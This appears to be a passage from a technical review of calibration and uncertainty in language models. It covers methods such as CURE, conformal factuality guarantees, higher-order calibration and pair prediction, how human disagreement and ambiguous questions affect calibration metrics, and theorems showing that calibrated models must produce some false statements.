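Liu and Wang's method, CURE, has the model reason about a question and list separate claims, each with a stated confidence. The program drops claims with confidence below 0.8 and prompts the model to write an answer from the rest. Training starts with supervised examples and a round of reinforcement learning that rewards relevant, checkable claims. It then uses DPO on two versions of the same claims, one with the model's original confidences and one with confidences that another language model has corrected to fit a judge's labels.

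A last round of GRPO rewards accuracy. It adds 0.4 for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one, so a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds 0.6. This round does not train the tokens that express confidence. Liu and Wang trained accuracy and calibration separately because training them together, with a Brier term in the reward, left about 95% of confidences above 0.9.

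The table follows Llama 3.1 8B through these stages on biographies.

| After this stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Supervised examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Corrected confidences | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy reward | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

CURE made the biographies much more accurate but worsened their calibration. Liu and Wang explain that the original model had uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the original model also had a slightly higher AUROC. The comparison is also inexact, because the original model's confidences came from token probabilities and a separate program extracted its claims.

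On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false answers, CURE improved both ECE (from 0.162 to 0.136) and AUROC (from 0.541 to 0.667) over the original model. The stage meant to improve calibration raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but left ECE at about 0.16. DPO on corrected confidences is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not require the confidences to match how often the claims are correct.

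Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from making fewer claims. The largest gain on biographies followed the stage that changed only confidences, which would be expected if better confidences let the program drop more false claims. Liu and Wang also measured recall on FactRBench, which supplies a reference list of claims for each question. They report that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the original model's, and that a higher threshold raises accuracy but lowers recall.

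### Leaving out what the model doubts

Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware generation marks each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds the answer from the reliable steps. To make training examples, they split each step into claims, checked the claims against search results and labelled the step reliable if the results supported a large enough share of them. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to remove or soften anything that relied on unreliable steps, without adding information. They trained on 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum, and trained the smaller models further to imitate larger ones.

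The table gives averages over five test sets, before and after training. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 100%.

| Model | Claims with support | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% | 65.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% | 61.5 → 71.8 |

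These are gains in factual accuracy. The Qwen3 models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, so they almost certainly contained fewer claims. Coverage fell only a little, but the cap can hide a loss. If the target is 20 claims, an answer that drops from 40 true claims to 20 still has 100% coverage. The missing text may have been mostly errors and padding, or included true claims beyond the target.

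Despite its name, the method has not been shown to improve calibration. Luo and colleagues report that the labels separated accurate from inaccurate steps better than the original model's judgements did, which is evidence of better discrimination. A label of "reliable" has no numerical value to compare with how often steps given that label are accurate. The labels do affect the answer, however. Randomly switching unreliable labels to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

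### A guarantee for the claims that remain

CURE's threshold of 0.8 does not guarantee a specific error rate. Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to long texts by removing the least certain claims until the remaining text is free of errors with a chosen probability.

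Suppose we have nine texts with every claim marked true or false. For each text we record the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if it has none. A threshold at that value removes every false claim from the text. In order, the nine values are

0, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93.

To make 80% of new texts free of error, we take the eighth value, 0.80, and keep only claims with a higher confidence. If a new text has claims at 0.97, 0.88, 0.76 and 0.40, we keep the first two. The new text also has its own value, which we cannot see. If the text comes from the same source as the other nine, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined order. The value falls in one of the lowest eight places with probability 0.8, and the threshold then removes all the text's false claims.

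In general, with n marked texts and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit requires that raising the threshold never makes a correct text incorrect, which is true when the method only deletes claims. With nine marked texts, k would be 10 for a 95% guarantee. Since there is no tenth value, we would have to delete every claim. We need at least 19 marked texts to avoid this.

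The confidences need not be calibrated, because the method uses only their order. For example, squaring them all would not change which claims are kept. The claims within a text need not be independent either, since the method counts whole texts. But it assumes that the texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the marked texts and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from one source satisfy this assumption. If a threshold was set using questions about landmarks, the guarantee does not extend to questions about medicine.

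Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over texts and depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a false claim in 10% of the filtered texts, an 80% guarantee may mean that only 70% are free of error. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the method tests each claim separately against the known facts. It can therefore delete a step from a worked solution but keep the conclusion that depends on that step.

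An empty text also counts as error-free, so the number of claims left matters too. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of error-free biographies from 30% to 80%, and of error-free solutions to mathematics problems from 75% to 95%, while keeping most of the claims. With Mistral 7B, Rubashevskii and colleagues found that the same method, at a target of 80%, removed 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per answer. Such losses are unavoidable when confidence scores rank claims poorly, because a threshold high enough to remove false claims with high scores also removes many correct ones.

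### Adapting the threshold to the question

One threshold for all questions can be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested this with 300 texts in each of eight categories. With Gemma 3 12B and a target of 80%, the share of texts without errors was 88% for films but only 65% for artworks.

Their adaptive version divides the marked texts into two sets. On one set, a small network learns to predict from the question how much uncertainty a claim can have before errors are likely. The other set is used to choose a single multiplier for these predicted limits. If the network predicts 0.5 for a question about an invention and 0.2 for one about an artwork, and the multiplier is 0.9, the program keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.45 for the invention and 0.18 for the artwork. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because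 the multiplier comes from texts that the network was not trained on.

With this method, 80% of the texts about films and 81% of those about artworks were free of errors. The average distance from the target across the eight categories fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points, though results varied more between random splits of the data. The adaptive version did not keep many more claims. For Mistral 7B, it still removed 82% of the correct ones and mainly changed which categories they came from.

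### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

An earlier paper, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), calls a text calibrated if a reader can use it to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor might read in a clinical note that the diagnosis is condition A "with 60% confidence", though B and C are possible, and give A a probability of 0.6. The note is calibrated for that doctor if such forecasts come true as often as their probabilities imply. This definition needs no list of claims, and it also covers phrases such as "I am fairly sure", whose meaning depends on the reader.

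Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarise them into one with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning. For a question with a known answer, the model wrote a paragraph on the topic, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The resulting texts were significantly better calibrated than those from models tuned only for factual accuracy, at similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, neither of which was part of the training.

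A text can meet this definition without being useful. A reader who ignores the text and always forecasts the base rate is calibrated, so any text would meet the definition for that reader. The log reward avoids this problem because it also favours discrimination. But it covers only the questions asked, so a false claim unrelated to them does not lower the model's reward.

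## What is the right probability when several answers are acceptable or people disagree?

Measuring calibration requires marking answers right or wrong, which is difficult for some questions. A request to name a desert animal has many right answers. "When was that building constructed?" cannot be answered until someone specifies the building. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a film review is positive or neutral. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over several answers in these cases, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, but the model should respond differently in each case.

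### The share of people who give an answer and the chance that it is acceptable

Suppose 100 people each name a desert animal, and 40 say "camel", 15 say "scorpion" and 3 say "fennec fox". The share who say "fennec fox" is 0.03, but the probability that this answer is acceptable is 1, because fennec foxes live in deserts. Camels and scorpions do too, so the probabilities of being acceptable add up to at least 3, while the shares of all the answers add up to 1.

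A language model trained to imitate text learns something closer to the share of people who would give each answer. The probability of a semantic class (a set of answers with the same meaning) can therefore be far below the chance that its answer is acceptable. When a clear question has several right answers, a model that knows one of them should give it with a confidence near 1, even if few people would have chosen it.

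If 70 of 100 readers call a film review positive, a model should report 0.7 for "positive", because no further fact would show that the other 30 were mistaken. But if seven of ten doctors think a tumour is malignant, a biopsy can show who is right. The model's probability should then match how often biopsies confirm cancer in such cases, which may not be 70% of the time.

An unclear question adds uncertainty about what the user meant. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) gives the example of South Africa's capital, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. The chance that an answer is the one the user wanted is

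P(acceptable) = Σ P(interpretation) × P(answer is right | interpretation).

Suppose 60% of the people who ask for South Africa's capital mean the seat of the executive, 30% mean the seat of parliament and 10% mean the seat of the highest appeal court. Even if a model can name all three cities correctly, its confidence in "Pretoria" can be only 0.6. An answer that names all three cities and their roles could raise its confidence almost to 1. A question about "that building" could refer to any building, so the model can't list every possible answer and should ask which building the user means.

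### Calibration when people disagree

When people disagree about a label, researchers often treat the most common one as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show how this affects the ECE. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which people judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new votes for each pair.

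A forecaster who reproduces these votes exactly would have an accuracy of 100%, because their top answer would always be the majority label. But that label gets only about 75% of the votes on average, so the forecaster's ECE would be 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that Baan and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier, matched the majority label 74% of the time and had an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa is better calibrated than a forecaster who knows every vote. The forecaster could reach an ECE of zero only by giving each majority label a probability of 1, which would hide the disagreement.

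The problem comes from using the majority label as the right answer. When 75% of annotators choose a label, 0.75 is the correct probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give it. It is too low as the probability that the label is the majority choice, because anyone who knows the votes can be certain of that. If researchers used one random vote per pair as the right answer instead, the exact forecaster's ECE would be zero apart from sampling noise.

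Even then, ECE would only compare averages over groups of pairs. Baan and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the prediction and the votes for each pair. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares. If the votes are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the classifier predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

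An invented example with two labels shows how this can happen. People vote 95 to 5 on half the items and 55 to 45 on the other half. A classifier always has confidence 0.95. It picks the majority label on all the items in the first half and 60% of those in the second, so its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0.15. Lowering every confidence to 0.80 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the average distance from the votes at 0.22. The predictions are now closer to the votes on the disputed items but no longer match them on the items where people nearly agree, because a single temperature cannot adjust the two groups separately.

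Baan and colleagues saw this pattern with RoBERTa. After temperature scaling, fewer of its predictions were very far from the votes, but fewer nearly matched them. To see how well a forecaster could realistically do, they used 20 of the 100 votes on each pair as a forecast. These forecasts had far fewer large errors than RoBERTa, with or without temperature scaling.

The distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human votes is reliable only with many votes per item. With one vote, it equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to that vote. It then rewards overconfidence, as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome does. The Brier score and log loss do not reward overconfidence, even with one vote per item.

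### A calibration error for labels that are probabilities

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, changes one term in the ECE. Where ECE uses the frequency of right answers in each bin, SMECE uses the average of labels that are themselves probabilities, such as vote shares:

SMECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average label_b − average prediction_b|

A forecaster who reproduces every vote share has a SMECE of exactly zero with any number of cases. In one of Leznik's simulations, a model that had learned the correct probabilities had an ECE of 0.1151 with 500 cases and with 10,000, because the simulation had rounded each probability to a label of 0 or 1. Leznik acknowledges that if the labels are instead drawn at random with the correct probabilities, the ECE of such a model approaches zero as the number of cases grows.

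Leznik also argues that a forecast of 0.99 would get a better ECE than a correct forecast of 0.51. That is true on average when ECE is computed on a single case, but not on a large group. With many cases whose true probability is 0.51, the ECE would be close to zero for the correct forecast and about 0.48 for the overconfident one.

Like ECE, SMECE compares averages within bins, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the invented example, the average vote share of the classifier's chosen labels is 0.73. If the classifier always had confidence 0.73, its SMECE for the chosen labels would be zero, but its average distance from the votes would still be 0.22.

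SMECE also assumes the labels are correct. Leznik imagines a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer. A model that copies the radiologist's confidence has a SMECE of zero even if only half of such scans show cancer. SMECE is therefore better suited to vote shares than to expert opinions that a later test can check.

### Why a model's probabilities alone cannot reveal its ignorance

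Free-form answers raise the same problem, with semantic classes in place of labels. Let p be the model's distribution over these classes, and p∗ the true distribution of answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define

total uncertainty = H(p∗) + KL(p∗‖p).

The entropy H(p∗) is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence is the epistemic part, and it is zero only when p equals p∗.

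Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If the true distribution is also 50/50, the KL divergence is zero and the prediction is exactly right. If one answer is certain, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can distinguish a correct 50/50 prediction from a failure to identify the certain answer.

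The argument works for any p over K answers. The true distribution might equal p, in which case the model has no epistemic uncertainty. It might instead put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. Since p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, the divergence is at least ln K.

If every question has exactly one right answer, we can learn much more from p. The KL divergence is then −ln of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, the divergence is at least 0.69, so widely scattered answers are always a sign of ignorance. Concentrated answers are usually a sign of knowledge, as long as the model's average log loss is low. This helps explain why uncertainty methods based on consistency have worked well on trivia questions.

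Comparing several models does not remove the problem. Suppose three models each assign probability 1 to a different answer. Their predictions differ as much as possible, but if the three answers are equally likely, the average of the predictions is exactly right.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two datasets that include questions with several answers. They estimated p∗ by counting how often each answer appeared in Wikipedia with keywords from the question, using another network to check that the text supported the answer. For a question about a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they estimated p∗ as 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.

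They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often each method gave higher uncertainty to the question with the larger KL divergence. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows results for base models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
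| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Network trained on Gemma's activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Some methods ranked the questions with the most evenly spread answers in roughly the reverse of the correct order. Smaller models were easier to assess. On MAQA, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for Gemma 3 1B, presumably because this model often didn't know any of the right answers and gave scattered guesses.

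### Are Wikipedia counts the true distribution?

The proof does not depend on the Wikipedia counts, but the ranking scores do. Outside artificial worlds such as ProbabilityBench, nobody can look up the true distribution. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts with two other large text collections and got similar distributions and mostly similar scores, so the counts are fairly stable. But all three sets of counts measure how often people write about a fact, which may not match how often they would give it as an answer.

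For many questions, no single distribution over the acceptable answers is correct. For example, the three components of the fire triangle are heat, fuel and oxygen, which appeared in Wikipedia 31, 32 and 25 times in this context. A model that always answers "fuel" when asked to name one component is always right, but its KL divergence from the distribution given by those counts is infinite because it gives the other two answers zero probability.

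Post-trained models often gave the same answer in nearly every sample. Tomov and colleagues consider this undesirable because the model fails to represent the distribution of answers, but it would not harm a user who asked for one example. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution, even with unlimited data. Their ranking scores measure how well a method detects a mismatch with the counts, so they do not directly measure how well it detects wrong answers.

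### Several right answers and unclear questions cause opposite failures

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 539 MAQA questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another asks for any one of several right answers, and a third leaves out essential information. For example, a clear question asks for a language spoken in the Jammu region of India, while its unclear version says only "that region". They marked each answer right or wrong, and an answer to an unclear question was right only if it asked for clarification or declined to answer.

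They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. Each method's score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as the answers it rates most uncertain are removed. A method scores 0 if it does no better than removing answers at random, and 1 if it removes them in the best possible order. The table gives the scores of four methods, averaged over the five models. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

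| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

All 16 methods had lower average scores when questions had several right answers or were unclear, though this pattern did not hold for every model. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, semantic entropy scored 0.640 on questions with several right answers and 0.611 on those with one.

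A model looks too uncertain when a question has several right answers. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten right answers, each has a probability of 0.1, the same as a random guess among ten options. Its sampled answers also differ, although all are right.

Unclear questions make a model look too certain. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, and their uncertainty was lower than on clear questions they answered incorrectly. A program that withholds uncertain answers would reject many correct answers when asked to name a desert animal, but accept a date for the wrong building when the question doesn't specify which building. Changing the program's uncertainty threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

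Goloburda and colleagues recommend a different action for each source of uncertainty. A model that lacks knowledge should look up the answer or abstain, and a model given an unclear question should ask the user to clarify it. If a clear question has several right answers, the model can confidently give any of them.

The tested models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.5% of the unclear questions and Qwen2.5 14B for 0.7%, while the other three, including GPT-4.1, never did. However, the prompt required a one-sentence reply with only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

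Detecting ambiguity separately may help predict a model's errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty scores predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained one error predictor for each kind of question and combined the two according to the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. They also tried adjusting a single predictor's score for ambiguity. Information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every uncertainty score they tested, in some cases by more than ten percentage points.

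Ambiguity is hard to estimate, though. On AmbigQA, individual uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, while the model's internal activations reached 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, which contradicts Tomov and colleagues' assumption that each question in the dataset has a single right answer.

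### Learning from two answers to the same question

A second independent answer to each question can help show whether a model's probability reflects disagreement among people or the model's own inability to tell cases apart. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and that gives a group of scans a probability of 0.5. Every scan may be borderline, so that half of doctors would recommend a cast. Or half the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and the model cannot tell them apart.

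With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the opinions are "yes" in either case. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the borderline scans but never on the clear ones. In general, for any group of scans,

P(both doctors say yes) − P(one doctor says yes)² = variance of the true probabilities.

The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the borderline scans and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the mixture of clear scans. If half the scans had a true probability of 0.3 and half 0.7, the variance would be 0.04, and the model's 0.5 would be off by 0.2 on every scan.

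Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict pairs of answers. The model predicts one answer, then sees it and predicts the other. A model that already knows the true distribution gains nothing from seeing the first answer, so any change in its prediction is a sign of ignorance. They define the confidence in an answer y as

C(y) = P(y) / P(y | another person has answered y).

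Suppose a model has not learned a distant digit of π and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. After seeing that somebody who knows the digit answered "7", it raises the probability of 7 to 1, so C is 0.1. When asked to name a desert animal, the model may also give "scorpion" a probability of 0.1. If it has learned how often people give that answer, seeing one more person say "scorpion" does not change the probability, so C is 1. Unlike the raw probability, C is not low merely because few people give an answer.

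Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of the model's answers that nobody would give is at most 1 minus the average C. The bound counts an answer as acceptable if there is any chance that a person in the training population would give it, so common misconceptions count as acceptable.

Researchers tested pair prediction on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The best pair-prediction model estimated the average squared error of its probabilities at 0.054, and the true error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its error at 0.014, when the true error was 0.053. The researchers then added classes and scrambled the centre of each photograph, which raised the true errors to about 0.15. The pair-prediction model estimated 0.153, while the ensemble still estimated 0.014.

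They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, on pairs of randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π. Filtering its output by C kept more statements, with a smaller share of false ones, than filtering by probability or by the size of the semantic class. But the pair predictions were not always calibrated. C should never exceed 1, yet it reached about 10,000 for a few malformed answers.

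### Higher-order calibration

Pairs determine the average and variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not their whole distribution. In Ahdritz and colleagues' method, the model predicts a mixture, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. The right mixture puts all its weight on 0.5 for the borderline scans, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear scans. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs for which it predicts a given mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture.

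The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(average probability) = average of H(p) + remainder,

where p varies over the mixture. The first part is the aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder is the epistemic uncertainty. For the borderline scans this gives 0.69 = 0.69 + 0, and for the clear scans it gives 0.69 = 0 + 0.69. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for a higher-order calibrated model, the aleatoric part equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs in the group. This requires no assumptions about how the data arise. It does not reveal the uncertainty of any single scan, because the model treats all the scans in the group alike.

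With k labels per input, researchers can test an approximate version of higher-order calibration, and its distance from the full version shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough if we measure uncertainty with 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy, because two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half this measure.

Researchers can collect several labels for the same input by asking several people, or by sampling repeatedly from a large model when they train a smaller one to imitate it. They cannot collect several labels for an event that happens once, such as a patient's recovery. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of classes. With five labels and ten classes, the method has to estimate how often each of 2,002 possible combinations occurs. Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes.

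### Finding out what the question means

Collecting several answers to each question can distinguish ignorance from real variation in the answers, but it doesn't show why the answers vary. Two people may name different capitals of South Africa because they understood the question differently, or different desert animals because both are right. A model might need to ask what the user meant in the first case, but not in the second.

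One approach is to have a language model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one and compare the answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, compare the clarified questions without answering them. If a user asks when the series *The Office* ended, their method lists clarifications such as the British and the American version, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups. It can also use a language model to estimate how likely each interpretation is, since most people who ask about the ten-dollar bill probably mean the American one.

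Comparing a model's answers to different clarifications of a question can mislead in two ways. A model that has learned only when the American series ended may give that date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers to two equivalent clarifications, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

On three benchmarks of text questions, image questions and database queries, the best version of the new method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633. The best method that compared answers reached 0.609. The gain is small, and both figures are close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but the new method generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Nahum and colleagues deliberately exclude clear questions with several right answers, so their method doesn't help with the desert animals example.

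A model can also use the possible answers to decide whether to ask for clarification. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which could mean the one with the highest tip or the highest occupied floor. If both interpretations lead to the same building, the model can name it without asking which one the user meant. The distinction matters only if a later question depends on it, such as how tall the building is.

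## Does a calibrated language model still make false statements?

A language model trained only on true text can have calibrated probabilities and still write false statements at a predictable rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala proved this for facts that follow no pattern. They define calibration by how often a model writes a statement, not by its confidence that an answer is right. Much of the confusion about the theorem comes from mixing up these two meanings.

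### A world of facts without a pattern

One of their examples is a sentence about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so a model that has not read it can only guess. A model that has learned how numbers work, however, can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. The theorem leaves out facts that can be worked out in this way, because a model has no statistical reason to get them wrong.

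Kalai and Vempala make several simplifying assumptions. The model writes without a prompt. Each training document states at most one fact, all the documents are true, and they are independent random draws from a fixed source. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, since there are countless false statements about what someone ate for lunch for each true one. Statements missing from the training text are all equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency, so the text gives no hint about which are true. Kalai and Vempala call this condition regularity.

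Most of these conditions make the model's task easier than in reality, where training text contains errors and users ask about things that don't exist. If the model makes false statements even under the assumed conditions, bad data cannot be the only cause.

### Calibration of what a model writes

Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that a model writes with the same probability. They call the model calibrated if every group makes up the same share of the model's output as of new documents from the source. Different wordings of a fact count as one statement.

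This is a weak requirement. A model that writes every possible statement equally often meets it, because there is only one group and it makes up 100% of both, yet nearly everything that model writes is false.

### The Good–Turing estimate

No training text contains every fact. The missing mass is the probability that a new document from the source states a fact that was absent from training. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

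missing mass ≈ (facts that appear exactly once) / (all recorded facts, counting repeats).

If 2,000 of 10,000 recorded facts appear exactly once, about 20% of the probability lies on unseen facts. If we set aside one record at random, its fact is missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which has a probability of 2,000/10,000. The record set aside is much like a new document, so about 20% of new documents should also state an unseen fact.

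### The lower bound

Suppose those 10,000 records contain 5,000 different facts. A billion other plausible statements do not appear in the records, and 10,000 of them are true. A model writes one of the 5,000 known facts 80% of the time and one of the billion unseen statements 20% of the time, choosing at random within each group. The model is calibrated because the two groups also make up about 80% and 20% of new documents. But only one in 100,000 of the unseen statements is true, so almost exactly 20% of what the model writes is false.

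Kalai and Vempala use a similar model to show that the bound cannot be much higher than the Good–Turing estimate. Their main proof covers every learning algorithm. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly the probability that they have in new documents. Since the training text gives no clue to which of them are true, nearly all of this probability falls on false ones. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

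share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the gap between the model's probability for a statement and the average frequency in that statement's group. The ratio of true to false statements is at most r, and n is the number of training documents. The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

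In the example, r is about 0.000015. For 99% certainty, δ is 0.01, and the last two terms are 0.0045 and 0.062. At least 13% of a calibrated model's statements would therefore be false. With a million records instead of 10,000, the last term would shrink to 0.006.

The bound depends on the type of fact. It gives no reason to expect errors about most country capitals, which appear many times in any large collection of text, but it can for dates from obituaries, which may appear only once. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so the theorem does not explain why language models have so often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the models lack the capacity to store so many titles.

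In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. The lists contained facts about films, such as the actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the share of false outputs to stay below the share of facts seen once.

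Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false outputs by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups, which included fine-tuned language models. The repetition moves probability from unseen statements to facts the model has already learned.

### Generating a statement is harder than recognizing one

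Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, extend the argument to prompts and to errors of other kinds. They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid responses and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a response if its probability of writing it exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors for a prompt. If V is the number of valid responses, then

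share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test − V/E − miscalibration.

Miscalibration now means the difference between the share of the model's output above the 1/E threshold and the share of real text above it.

Suppose a model always gives the right date for 80% of the birthdays that people ask for, and assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 for the remaining 20%. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date for the remaining 20%, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. The right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, so V/E is 2/364. Miscalibration is zero, so the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 = 0.195. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 0.200.

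The same bound applies to patterns a model cannot represent. Older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

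Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The figure is approximate because their bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is 0.90 with 10,000 examples, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, but only 0.015 with 100 million. The conclusion also requires low miscalibration, which they expect in base models because if miscalibration were high, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the log loss.

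### Can a model avoid false statements by giving up calibration?

In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain, although many people have concluded that it is inevitable. In their 2025 paper, they describe a program that never makes a false statement because it answers only with a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

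The theorem permits this because such a program is miscalibrated as a model of text. Suppose the birthday model answers "I don't know" about every unknown person, while the source always gives a date. The model makes no errors, but its miscalibration is 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 in the bound. It also predicts its training text much less well. It gives zero probability to every new birthday, so its log loss on new documents is infinite.

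Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, and Kalai and colleagues' bound already accounts for such text. People write those words when they lack a fact, so training on them gives a model little information about which facts it has failed to learn.

However, giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all the training text is true, so a model that makes false statements must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates almost always makes false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

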